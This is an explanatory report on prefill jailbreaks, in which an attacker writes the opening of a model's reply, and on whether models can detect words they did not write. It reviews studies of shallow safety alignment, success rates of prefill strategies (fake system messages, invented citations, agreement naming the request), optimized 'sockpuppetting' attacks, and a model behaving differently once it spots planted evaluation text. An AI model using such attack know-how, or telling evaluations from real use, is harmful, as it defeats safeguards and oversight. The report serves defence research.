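# Can a language model defend itself against jailbreaks by noticing words it did not write?

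## How someone else's words get into a model's reply

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a language model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In most jailbreaks, the attacker changes the request by rewording it, wrapping it in a story, or adding a string of characters that a search program found. In a smaller group, the attacker writes the first words of the reply, labeled as the model's own, and the model continues from there. One proposed defense is to have the model recognize that it did not write those words, since it might then decline to continue them. Whether this could work depends on how a chat model handles a conversation.

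### One stream of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the distribution as

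P_M(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where M is the model, x is the request, and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens of the reply so far.

To make a chat model, developers take a model that has learned to predict raw text and train it further on text formatted as conversations. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose software many people use to run public models, describes this formatting. A template turns a list of messages, each with a role and some content, into a single token sequence, usually with control tokens that mark where each message starts and whose it is. The usual roles are system (the developer's standing instructions), user, and assistant (the model). The choice of control tokens is arbitrary. Two chat models trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different ones, and each would do drastically worse with the other's. The template ends the sequence with a marker that opens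 an assistant turn, so that the model writes a reply. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead.

Role labels also indicate how far a model should trust the text they mark. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the user label marks text as external and possibly hostile. Agents, which are models that act through software tools, have another label for what the tools return, which the model should use but never obey. Reasoning models have one for the working they write before an answer. The assistant label marks text as the model's own output, which it should trust and continue. Attackers exploit this when they plant the opening of a reply.

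The model also keeps no private record of what it said. Hugging Face's beginner material, *Messages and Special Tokens*, says that it "does not 'remember' the conversation". It rereads the whole conversation every time. Developers who call a model through a company's programming interface (an API) send the full history with each request by default, including the model's earlier replies. Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, *Using the Messages API*, says, "Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude." OpenAI's API also lets developers supply messages under the assistant role, and OpenAI's *Create items* describes such messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions".

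So tokens the model sampled and tokens a stranger typed enter the computation in the same way. If an attacker typed exactly the tokens the model would have sampled, the formula above would give the same distribution for the next token, and no training could teach the model to tell the two cases apart. The company that runs the model can log what the model generated, but the model has only the text and must infer from it whether it would have written this here. That inference can never be certain, because sampling is random and models sometimes write unlikely things.

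### What a prefill is

In ordinary generation the first token of the reply comes from P_M(· | x), the model's distribution given the request alone. With a prefill, someone else fixes the first k tokens of the reply, which Struppek and colleagues write as ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and the model's first free choice is token k+1:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P_M(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

The tilde means "drawn from". Every later token depends on the request, the planted tokens and whatever the model has added since. Planting tokens only replaces the model's first k draws, and leaves the request and the model's parameters unchanged.

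Anthropic's guide gives a harmless example of prefilling. A user asks for the Latin for "ant" and offers three lettered options. The developer starts the model's reply with "The answer is" and an opening bracket, and limits the model to one more token. The model returns "C". The interface sends back only this continuation, so the developer's code has to add it to the prefilled text.

A prefill attack uses the same operation to make the model continue with content it would otherwise refuse to produce. In the simplest version, the attacker starts the reply with a sentence that agrees to help and restates the request. Safety training typically makes a refusal highly probable in the first tokens of a reply to a harmful request, but here the attacker writes those tokens instead of the model.

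Engineers also use "prefilling" for the stage at which a model processes its prompt and stores intermediate results to save time later. *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates this sense from the planted opening, which is the only sense that matters here.

### Four places, and who can write in them

Forged text can go at the start of the reply, in the reasoning before it, or in an earlier turn. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested all three in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked questions with no moral weight, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, so that nobody could mistake a refusal of harmful content for recognition of foreign text. In one condition they wrote roughly the first 25 words of the answer, arguing for the option the model does not normally choose, and stopped mid-sentence. In another they wrote part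 of the reasoning that comes before the answer, and again stopped mid-sentence. In the third they invented a complete earlier turn in which the model had already committed to an answer, followed by a user message asking for one final answer.

The fourth place is outside the model's side of the conversation. Ye and colleagues put text in the style of the model's private reasoning into user messages and tool results, where it is correctly labeled as user or tool text.

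In this report, foreign text means any text under the assistant label that the model did not generate in this conversation. Injected text means text that an attacker places in a user message, a tool result or a fabricated earlier turn, rather than in the reply in progress. A fabricated earlier turn under the assistant label is both foreign and injected.

Access varies a good deal with who the attacker is.

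| Where the text sits | Developer calling a hosted model | Person running an open-weight model | Author of a web page an agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reply | On some models | Yes | No |
| Reasoning before the answer | On few models | Yes | No |
| Fabricated earlier assistant turn | Usually | Yes | No |
| User message or tool result | Yes | Yes | Tool result only |

The first column depends on company policy, which changes. Anthropic's interface accepts prefills only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek offers them as a test feature, and its *Chat Completions API* lists two fields, one that forces the start of the answer and one that supplies the start of the reasoning. Reasoning is harder to reach at other companies. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes returning reasoning to the developer in encrypted form, and Anthropic encrypts its models'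 reasoning too. Where Wang and colleagues could not write into a closed model's real reasoning, they opened an imitation reasoning block in the visible answer instead.

On Anthropic's newest models, according to the company's *Preserved thinking*, the interface now checks that each block of reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. The check relies on records, so the model does not have to recognise anything itself. Anthropic added it to stop rivals from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, and it does not cover everything under the assistant label. The company's developer guide to preserved thinking explains how to add a turn that another provider's model wrote, which leaves Claude's earlier reasoning valid.

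Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can prefill its reply without permission. If the last message in the list has the assistant role, Hugging Face's standard text-generation tool assumes that it is a prefill and continues it. The user can prefill the reasoning and leave it open, or prefill the answer, which closes the reasoning block before the model has written anything in it. Struppek and colleagues point out that companies can filter a hosted model's inputs and outputs, but anyone running a local copy can switch such filters off. Users must also be able to switch off a statistical test that runs beside the model. Only recognition trained into the parameters would remain as a defense, and the attacker can alter the parameters too.

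Someone who writes a web page is in the weakest position to put words into a model's reply. Their text reaches the model as a tool result, so they cannot place any of it under the assistant label and can only write something that sounds as if it belonged there. An ordinary user of a chat product is in only a slightly better position, since they control only the user messages.

### What honest people use prefills for

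Developers mostly write the start of a model's reply to control its format. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, an older guide, recommends starting the reply with a single opening brace when a program needs data in the JSON format. The model then goes straight to the data, without an introduction that would break the program. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* gives the example of starting the reply with the opening of a code block, which forces the model to answer in Python. Developers could ask for the same formats in an instruction, but that does not guarantee how the reply will begin, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that models struggle when a prompt contains several constraints.

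Anthropic's older guide also suggests prefilling a character's name in brackets to keep a long role-play on track, with Sherlock Holmes as the example. The planted text can also be another model's prose. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, when one Claude model stops partway through a reply with a refusal, a developer can have a second, eligible model continue the unfinished text. The interface allows this even on models that otherwise reject prefills, if the developer presents a token issued with the refusal.

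Safety researchers also often insert words a model did not write, and Wang and colleagues list several of their methods. Some evaluators write the beginning of a transcript in which the model misbehaves, then check whether it continues to misbehave. Others replay one model's transcripts through another. Editing or replacing an untrusted model's output is also a basic technique in AI control, the study of how to use a model safely without trusting it. Wang and colleagues studied whether models recognize inserted text because they feared that recognition would undermine this work. A model that recognizes that someone else wrote its past misbehavior may behave better than it otherwise would.

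### The defence as an argument

Wang and colleagues call a model's ability to tell tampered assistant text from its own "prefill awareness". If this ability can disrupt an evaluator's test, it might also disrupt an attack. Struppek and colleagues want safeguards inside the model because other safeguards cannot be relied on in open-weight models. Together, these ideas suggest a defence that rests on five premises.

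1. Attack text differs from what the model would have written in that place.
2. The model, or a test run on its probabilities, can register the difference.
3. Registering the difference changes what the model does next.
4. Honest uses of prefills survive.
5. Attackers cannot cheaply remove the difference.

All five are open to test, and the defence needs every one of them.

An attacker has little reason to plant an opening that the model would have written anyway, so planted openings tend to be ones the model was unlikely to write. But a model that almost always refuses still gives a small probability to many compliant openings, and that probability may be much higher for a bland opening than for an eager one.

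The second premise covers more than one ability. Wang and colleagues measure detection by asking the model, in a follow-up turn, whether any of its earlier text was planted. A statistical test uses only the probability the model assigned to each token. The two methods could easily disagree about the same passage. Text injected into a user message or a tool result is already labeled as someone else's, and the danger is that the model treats it as its own anyway. Ye and colleagues argue that this happens because models identify a speaker largely by how the text sounds.

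The third premise is easy to satisfy with an outside test, because software can halt the reply when the test detects planted text. It is less certain that a model will change course when it notices the text itself. Wang and colleagues therefore score detection separately from resistance, which means that the continuation turns away from the direction the planted text set. A model can return to its usual answer without reporting that anything was wrong, or follow the planted text to the end and then, when asked, correctly say that it didn't write it.

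The fourth premise has a problem, because the model didn't write the opening brace or the bracketed "Sherlock Holmes" either, so a perfect recogniser would flag both. If every flag stopped the reply, the defence would amount to a ban on prefills, which a company can impose without any recognition. If only some flags stopped it, the defence would need another way to decide which openings are dangerous, and it is unclear how much recognition would add to judging whether the content is harmful.

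The fifth premise is in doubt mainly because the attacker can adapt to the defence. Anyone with an open-weight model can compute the same probabilities as the defender's test and discard the openings that fail it. Rewriting also takes little effort. Li and colleagues had a second model revise the prefill after each failed attempt, though their aim was to make the attack succeed, not to make the text look natural. The opening still has to push the model towards compliance, which limits the attacker, but only experiments can show how natural it can look while doing so.

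## Why prefill attacks work and how often they succeed

A few planted words can undo a refusal because safety training mostly changes how a model starts its replies. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this shallow safety alignment. After the first few tokens of a reply, a shallowly aligned chat model continues text much as its base model would, the version that has only learned to predict raw text. Vega and colleagues showed in 2023 that simple prefills got past the safety training of early open-weight models. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues jailbroke the whole Claude family by combining prefills with a random search over added text.

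### Safety training and the first few tokens

Refusals nearly always start the same way. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. Qi and colleagues then reversed the prefill attack by starting the replies of base models, which have no safety training, with a refusal. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without a prefill, and to 2.1% when its reply began "I apologize, but I cannot". The same prefill lowered the Gemma-7B base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The text that base models are trained on contains many refusals, and people who refuse something rarely do it in the next sentence. Training can therefore make a model look safe by raising only the probability of a few opening words.

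To see whether real safety training had taken this shortcut, they had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each instruction and compared chat and base models along those answers. At position k, both models see the request x and the first k−1 tokens of the harmful answer. The distance between their predictions for the next token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(k) = Σᵥ P_chat(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) · log [ P_chat(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ]

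The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and D(k) is zero when the two models agree exactly. For both Llama and Gemma, D(k) was far higher over the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer is under way, safety training has little influence on what comes next. Prefilling the first k tokens of these answers confirmed this. As k grew, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

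Ordinary training gives a model little practice at refusing once a harmful answer has begun. In supervised training, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and people don't normally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes replies that the model generated itself, and as the model learns to refuse from the first words, fewer of those replies open by agreeing to help. If only one reply in ten thousand opens that way, training can penalize what follows in only about one reply in ten thousand.

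A more recent experiment fits this account. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how strongly a standard training method and a staged one suppress the tokens of unsafe replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, the staged method suppressed them 2.7 times as strongly on average, and the models it produced resisted prefills better.

### What happens inside the model

A prefill might still work by making the model lose track of the fact that the request is harmful. Kwon (2026) tested this in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* on four open-weight models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. For every token it reads, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Kwon trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations at the last token of the request, and it did so almost perfectly.

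A short affirmative prefill then cut refusals on one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 100% to 3%. The prefill comes after the request, and the computation at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the attack cannot change the activations that the probe reads. The model had represented the harmful requests it went on to answer as clearly harmful. They scored 0.975 on average on the probe's scale from 0 to 1, against 0.055 for harmless requests. The harm signal also still had some influence, since a weaker prefill left the model refusing 41 of 70 requests, and the probe's score predicted moderately well which ones.

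Kwon next looked for the point in the reply where refusal fails, by adding the activation pattern for "harmful" back into attacked replies at different positions within a short window, made up of the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding the pattern over the first half of the window restored refusal on 42% of requests, about as many as adding it over the whole window. Adding it over the second half restored refusal on only 6% of requests, even at double strength. Kwon also measured how the model's activations early in a reply differ between a refusal and an attacked reply, and added that difference to attacked replies on new requests. This restored refusal on 74% of them, while a random change of the same size had no effect.

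Attention is the part of the network through which the computation at one token draws on earlier tokens. In the most informative experiment, Kwon blocked the first generated tokens from attending to the prefill, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the input, and refusals did not rise (1%). In a base model, which has no trained refusals to restore, blocking the prefill reduced the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. Most of the prefill's effect must therefore come from ordinary text continuation, since text that starts to give an answer usually goes on to give it. There was also a small effect specific to safety training, as blocking the prefill shifted more probability to refusal words in the chat model than in the base model.

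No single layer or attention head turned out to be responsible for refusal. Qwen2.5-1.5B still refused every time after any one of its heads was removed. Refusal can still be disabled by editing a model's parameters. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and removed it from the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B one layer at a time. Counting the best of 96 settings for each request, they obtained harmful answers to 97% of the requests in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark.

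Kwon's full set of experiments covers only two small models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same prefill was less effective, and the model still refused 24% of harmful requests. Blocking attention did not clearly restore refusals in the chat version of that model, although the base version behaved as before. Kwon also identified refusals by matching phrases, but this probably had little effect on the main result, because 94% of the Qwen2.5-1.5B replies without a refusal phrase contained real harmful content when checked.

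A model's activations can also carry a signal of harm later in a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant turn into the middle of a harmful reply. Activations at those tokens indicated that the content was harmful, and the signal was clearer the longer the reply had run. It was much weaker at the ordinary generated tokens.

Neither study tested whether a model detects that someone else wrote the opening of its response. But both weaken the premise that detecting this would change what the model does next. The models represented the request as harmful, which their training had taught them to act on, and still continued from the opening. A signal that someone else wrote the opening could be just as easy to override, particularly since ordinary safety training doesn't teach models to act on it.

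### How often untailored prefills succeed

Struppek and colleagues ran the largest test of prefill attacks, on 50 open-weight models from six developers. They used five variants of each of 23 strategies, none tailored to a particular model, and so tested each request with 115 prefills. A Gemma 3 model with its refusals removed wrote the prefills for 20 strategies, and simple programs scrambled text for the other three. The main set of requests was ClearHarm, which has 179 unambiguously harmful questions that focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

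Two other models judged the answers without seeing the prefills. One scored each answer from 0 to 5 on how much it would help someone do harm, and the other classified it as harmful or not. An answer counted as a success only if the first judge gave it at least 4 and the second called it harmful.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Let S(r, a) be 1 if any of the five variants of strategy a succeeds on request r, and 0 otherwise. With R requests, the two main measures are:

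Best single strategy = maxₐ (1/R) Σᵣ S(r, a)

Any strategy = (1/R) Σᵣ maxₐ S(r, a)

The first applies to an attacker who uses the same strategy for every request, and the second to an attacker who tries all 115 prefills on each request.

Among the six large recent models the study features, the best single strategy succeeded on over 90% of requests to Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next Instruct. It succeeded on 74% for GLM-4.7 and about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. When attackers could use every strategy, they succeeded on close to 100% of requests for every model except Qwen3-Next Thinking, where they succeeded on 75%. Repeated tries explain part of this, since DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 83% of requests in the same number of tries without any prefill.

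Larger models were no safer. Within most families, the attack success rate with any strategy was about the same at every size, and among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models the larger ones were more vulnerable. This suggests that scale alone may not teach models to recognize words they did not write, although these models differ in training as well as size.

Reasoning models often refused too late. Struppek and colleagues put most of their prefills at the start of the reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models typically wrote the harmful content there, often as orderly steps or working code. Many then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues reasonably counted these cases as successful attacks, because anyone running the model locally can read the harmful content in its reasoning, even if the model notices something wrong when it starts its final answer.

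GPT-OSS was harder to attack in this way. When attackers prefilled its reasoning, the 120-billion-parameter version usually explained why the request was not allowed and then refused, and all the strategies together succeeded on only 25% of requests. Leaving the reasoning empty and prefilling the answer instead raised success to at least 99%, but skipping the reasoning also made the model less accurate. GPT-OSS normally scored 96.2% on a set of mathematics problems, and nearly every strategy lowered that score by 10 to 54 percentage points. The loss is probably smaller for harmful requests that call for known facts.

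### Whether strange openings do worse

If models resisted prefills because the text looked foreign, the strangest openings should fail most often. Struppek and colleagues report each strategy's mean success rate across the six large models, using the empty-reasoning version of the attack for GPT-OSS.

| Kind of opening | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Imitation of a system message that approves the request | 73.7% |
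| Invented scholarly citation on the topic | 67.5% |
| Announcement of instructions on the topic | 67.3% |
| Agreement that names the request | 47.1% |
| Generic agreement | 19.6% |
| Agreement with each word spelled backwards | about 18% |
| Claim that the information has an innocent purpose | about 15% |

An opening's strangeness didn't predict how often it succeeded. The most successful opening was a system message in the middle of the model's own reply, which a model has almost no reason to write. The least successful was a claim of an innocent purpose, even though it was in fluent English.

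When the agreement that names the request was written backwards, its success rate fell from 47.1% to about 18%. Other openings that broke up the text with punctuation or emojis also did badly. The models could have recognized that they had not written these openings, but a model that cannot make sense of an opening may also fail to produce a useful answer. Results on harmless mathematics problems support the second explanation. Most prefills hardly changed the scores of the two Qwen3-Next models, but backwards and fragmented openings lowered them. The models had no reason to refuse a mathematics problem, so the scrambling itself probably damaged the replies.

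An opening's success seems to depend more on how far it commits the model than on how odd it looks. Openings that named the topic were consistently more successful than generic ones. Kwon saw something similar. Adding the "harmful" pattern back restored refusal on 86% of requests after a one-word agreement, but on at most 12% after a long agreement that promised detailed steps. These results don't rule out recognition. Struppek and colleagues did not measure how probable the openings were under each model, or ask the models whether they had written them, so their ranking cannot separate recognition from the other explanations.

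A smaller study gives somewhat more support to the idea that models recognize words they did not write. In *Sockpuppetting*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tested three versions of a prefill that agrees to the request and names it: one plain, one ending in a colon and a line break, and one written as a bold title. On Qwen3-8B, the colon and line break raised success from 61% to 98%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain version worked about as well as the one with the colon and line break, at 75%. They suggest that models may reject openings too unlike their usual style, and note that none of the three models naturally starts a reply the way the standard prefill does. A simpler possible explanation for the Qwen result is that the colon and line break leave the model exactly where the first line of an answer belongs, with no unfinished sentence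 that it could turn into a refusal.

They also combined prefilling with optimization in an attack they call sockpuppetting. A search program uses the model's parameters to find a string that, placed at the start of the assistant turn, makes a sentence agreeing to the request as likely as possible. On Llama-3.1-8B, a string that made this sentence fairly likely jailbroke the model on 3 of 100 requests, and one that made it much more likely succeeded on 71. The best version of the attack beat a comparable search over the user's message by up to 64 percentage points, though much of the gap disappeared once both searches targeted the same sentence. It also took far more computing time than the three simple prefills, and still did worse than they did on Llama and Qwen.

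Gemma-7B resisted best. The three simple prefills together succeeded on only 22% of requests, compared with 90% for Llama and 99% for Qwen. Under the optimized attacks, Gemma often produced something close to the agreeing sentence and then immediately refused. This resistance need not involve recognising foreign text, because a model that refuses after its own agreement could refuse after a planted one for the same reason.

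### Why the published rates differ so much

Li and colleagues had a second model revise the prefill after each failure and reported success rates of up to 99.82% on AdvBench for some of their six models. Other tests found much lower rates. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 49.6% for five models before any extra training, with the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer as the prefill. Kuo and colleagues got 10% on Llama-3.1-8B.

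The lowest rates come from 2026 tests by Kien Do, a developer at the security company TrendAI, on models hosted by other companies and models that TrendAI ran itself. Prefill attacks succeeded in 15.7% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8.3% on Claude 4 Sonnet, 1.4% on GPT-4o and 0.5% on GPT-4o-mini. Amazon's and Anthropic's interfaces blocked the attack on some other models by rejecting the prefill before it reached them. According to Do, an OpenAI engineer said the company decided not to offer prefills because the technique "gets around some of our policy/safety training".

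| Study | Requests | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | 179 from ClearHarm | Any of five variants of the best strategy, with both judges agreeing | About 32% to over 90% on six large models |
| Dotsinski and Eustratiadis | 100 from AdvBench | Any of three prefills, one judge | 22%, 90% and 99% on three models |
| *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* | HarmBench | Average over five prefill lengths | 49.6% across five models |
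| Kuo and colleagues | AdvBench | One generic prefill, one judge | 10% on Llama-3.1-8B |
| Do | Malicious code and leaked system prompts | Each of 420 attempts counted separately | 0.5% to 15.7% |

Do's results don't show that commercial models are much safer than open-weight ones. Only 3.3% of attempts succeeded against Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that TrendAI ran itself. For the same model, Struppek and colleagues report success rates of 82% with the best strategy and 98% when success with any strategy counts.

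The number of tries explains a good part of this gap. Do's figure is the share of attempts that worked, while Struppek and colleagues report the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked. If every attempt succeeded 3.3% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 115 would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.033)¹¹⁵ ≈ 98%

Real attempts on the same request are not independent, because when one prefill fails, similar ones tend to fail too. The close match with the measured 98% is therefore a coincidence. The same formula gives only 15% for five tries, far below the 82% that the best strategy achieved, so the prefills and the requests must matter as well. Do's tests asked for malicious code or tried to make a model reveal its system prompt, and many used openings that did not name the request.

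The wording of a prefill can make a large difference to how often the attack succeeds. Kuo and colleagues used one generic opening for every AdvBench request to Llama-3.1-8B, which raised the success rate from 5% to 10%. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis named the request in the opening and reached 75% on the same model and benchmark. The two studies also used different judges, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

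The choice of judge can change the measured success rate a lot. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis first used Llama-3.1-8B as their judge, but replaced it after finding that it counted answers as refusals just because they included a warning. Struppek and colleagues used two judges. For Qwen3-14B, the best strategy's success rate was 91% according to one judge and 98% according to the other, but 55% when both had to accept the same answer.

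The attack's success rate after many tries matters most for a recognition-based defence when attackers run the model themselves. They can repeat the attack as often as they like and keep the one answer that works, so the defence has to catch nearly every attempt. A company that hosts a model can also count failed attacks and close the attacker's account.

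## Improbable, written by another, or out of character: three things a model can notice

The first premise of the recognition defence is that attack text differs from what the model would have written in that place. The text may be improbable, meaning the model gave it a low probability there; foreign, meaning someone else wrote it; or out of character, meaning its content conflicts with the preferences and rules that training gave the model. A typical prefill attack has all three properties, so they are easy to confuse. But a defence can respond only to the property it detects, and in many ordinary cases a text has one without the others.

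### Four passages that separate them

| Passage | Improbable? | Foreign? | Out of character? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opening brace that a developer plants to get JSON | Often | Yes | No |
| A rare word that the model's own sampling produced | Yes | No | No |
| A harmful answer that the model gave unaided | Not necessarily | No | Yes |
| An attacker's copy of a genuine reply | Same as the original | Yes | Same as the original |

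When a developer prefills a response with an opening brace, the model did not write that brace and often assigns it a low probability, but the brace breaks no rule. Text the model did not write is therefore weak evidence of an attack wherever developers routinely use prefills.

Sampling sometimes produces improbable words. If a model gives a word a one-in-a-thousand chance, it will write that word about once in every thousand such places, and nothing in the text will show that the model wrote it.

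Models also produce harmful text without any help, as DeepSeek-R1 did for most of Struppek and colleagues' requests, given enough tries. A perfect detector of foreign text would let all of those answers through. The same problem arises in a successful prefill attack, where the attacker may write one sentence and the model writes the harmful steps that follow. The detector has to act on the opening, because the later steps are the model's own and may be quite probable once the opening is in place.

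Text copied from the model's own output is the hardest case. Suppose an attacker asks a model the same harmful question many times, keeps the one reply that starts to comply, and inserts its opening into a new conversation. The model did not write the text in that conversation, but it processes the copy exactly as it did the original, so only a record of what the model generated can distinguish them.

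A short calculation shows how much the text can still reveal. Let π be the share of replies to this request that have a planted opening, and let Q(y) be the probability that an attacker plants the opening y. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone planted y is

Pr(planted | y) = π Q(y) / [π Q(y) + (1 − π) P_M(y | x)]

If the attacker copies genuine openings at random, Q equals P_M and the result is π, so the defender learns nothing from reading the text. An attacker who copies only compliant openings is easier to detect. If the model complies once in 1,000 tries, Q is 1,000 times P_M for those openings. With one reply in 100 planted, the probability that a compliant opening was planted is then about 91%. But all of this evidence comes from the opening's compliance with a harmful request, which a filter that judged only the content could also detect. Either method would also flag the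 rare genuine reply that complies, which a company would want to stop too.

In experiments, models also respond differently to these properties. Wang and colleagues report that a mismatch in style mainly affects whether a model says a passage is not its own, while a clash with its preferences mainly affects whether it returns to its usual answer. A passage's content can also distort a model's judgment of who wrote it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), models said they had intended 25.3% of prefilled replies, and they generally said this less often about harmful replies than safe ones. A model that disowns a harmful reply may therefore be reacting to the harm, without having noticed that someone else wrote the opening.

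### Comparing a reply with an earlier intention

A model asked whether it meant to write a word could reread the conversation and judge afresh whether the word fits. Or it could use what it computed just before the word appeared, when its activations already carried a prediction of the reply. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls this earlier prediction an intention and tests whether Anthropic's Claude models refer back to it.

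In each trial, Lindsey asked the model to name the word that came to mind when it read a short sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall. Lindsey forced the reply to be a random word, like "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models usually called it an accident.

Lindsey then changed the model's activations without changing the text. To find a pattern that represents bread, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for other words. Adding this pattern to the activations at the sentence's tokens, before the planted word, made Claude Opus 4.1 disown "bread" significantly less often. In two published examples, the model invented a reason for having thought of the planted word.

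Two controls tested explanations for this result. The first added the pattern for a random word, to see whether any disturbance would have the same effect. It reduced the disavowals less than the matching pattern did. The second added the matching pattern after the planted word, at the tokens of the follow-up question, and had no similar effect. If having the pattern for "bread" present during the question were enough, this should have worked too. Rereading the text should not have changed the model's verdict either, because the text was the same in every condition. The model's answer seems to depend on whether the planted word matches something it had computed before the word appeared.

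Lindsey suggests that attention heads could make this comparison by checking whether information from the word in the reply agrees with information from the reply that the model had predicted. Training could favour such a mechanism because information about whether recent text was likely helps a model predict what comes next.

Another possible explanation is that the added pattern may have changed what the sentence meant to the model, so that "bread" became a reasonable answer to it even on rereading. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence word for word, so the wording survived, but the sentence could still have gained an association with bread. Lindsey also describes rereading and recalling an intention as two ends of a spectrum, since a model can draw on anything it computed in between.

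The experiment also differs greatly from a jailbreak. It used single words, and a random word is much more out of place than a fluent sentence that agrees to help. It tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, with one wording of the question. The effect appeared only in certain layers, the successive stages of computation in the network, and peaked slightly past the middle. It was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

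The question was about intention, and a model can write a word it didn't intend. A model that compares its reply with an earlier prediction would probably disown a rare word that its own sampling produced, because that word, like an inserted one, doesn't match the prediction. It would probably also accept text written by an attacker if that text matched the prediction.

A follow-up, *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), gives more direct evidence for the comparison, this time in the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers gave Llama open-ended prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. They told it to answer and then report whether someone had planted the start of its answer. Chat models often settle on a topic before they write the first word, and the researchers suspected that Llama stored this choice in its activations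 at the tokens of the user's message.

To test this, they replaced the stored computations for the open prompt with those from a prompt that asked about a specific topic, such as haggis. When the model had freely chosen its topic, the swap could make it report a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight subject areas they tried, though the best moment for the swap varied. When they had prefilled an opening about haggis, the same swap made the model stop reporting it. In the five areas where short prefills reliably led the model to report them, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell from 56–99% to under 1% in four areas and to 16% in the fifth.

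The swap still worked when it was made after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. This suggests that the model makes the comparison only when it is about to report on it. In an attack, nobody asks for a report while the model is replying, so this ability may do nothing to interrupt the reply. A company could have the model asked for a report partway through, which would take some extra computation, but someone running the model at home could leave that step out.

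G. and Lindsey also found an effect that needs no question. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the probability of token v, and H is low when the model strongly favours one continuation. Each of five chat models had lower entropy when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's replies to the same prompts. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (about 0.14 to 0.58 bits) in models with about 70 billion. A base model showed no such gap.

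Part of this effect comes from an internal measure of how surprising the latest token was, and raising that measure increased the entropy of what followed. The model did not use this measure when it explicitly reported prefilling. Swapping only the part of the activations that represents surprise and entropy did not change the model's verdict, while swapping the rest changed it as much as the full swap did. So, at least in this Llama model, registering that text is improbable and reporting that someone planted it are separate processes.

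G. and Lindsey suggest that a model's sensitivity to prefills could be the basis for a defence against jailbreaks, but they didn't test one. Higher entropy means that probability is spread over more continuations, but these could all be different ways of complying.

### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

Lindsey also ran a test with no planted reply, which other researchers have since repeated on open-weight models. The researcher adds the pattern for a concept to the model's activations, then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting. A prefill attacker doesn't need to interfere with activations, but the test shows the kind of tampering detection a model might have.

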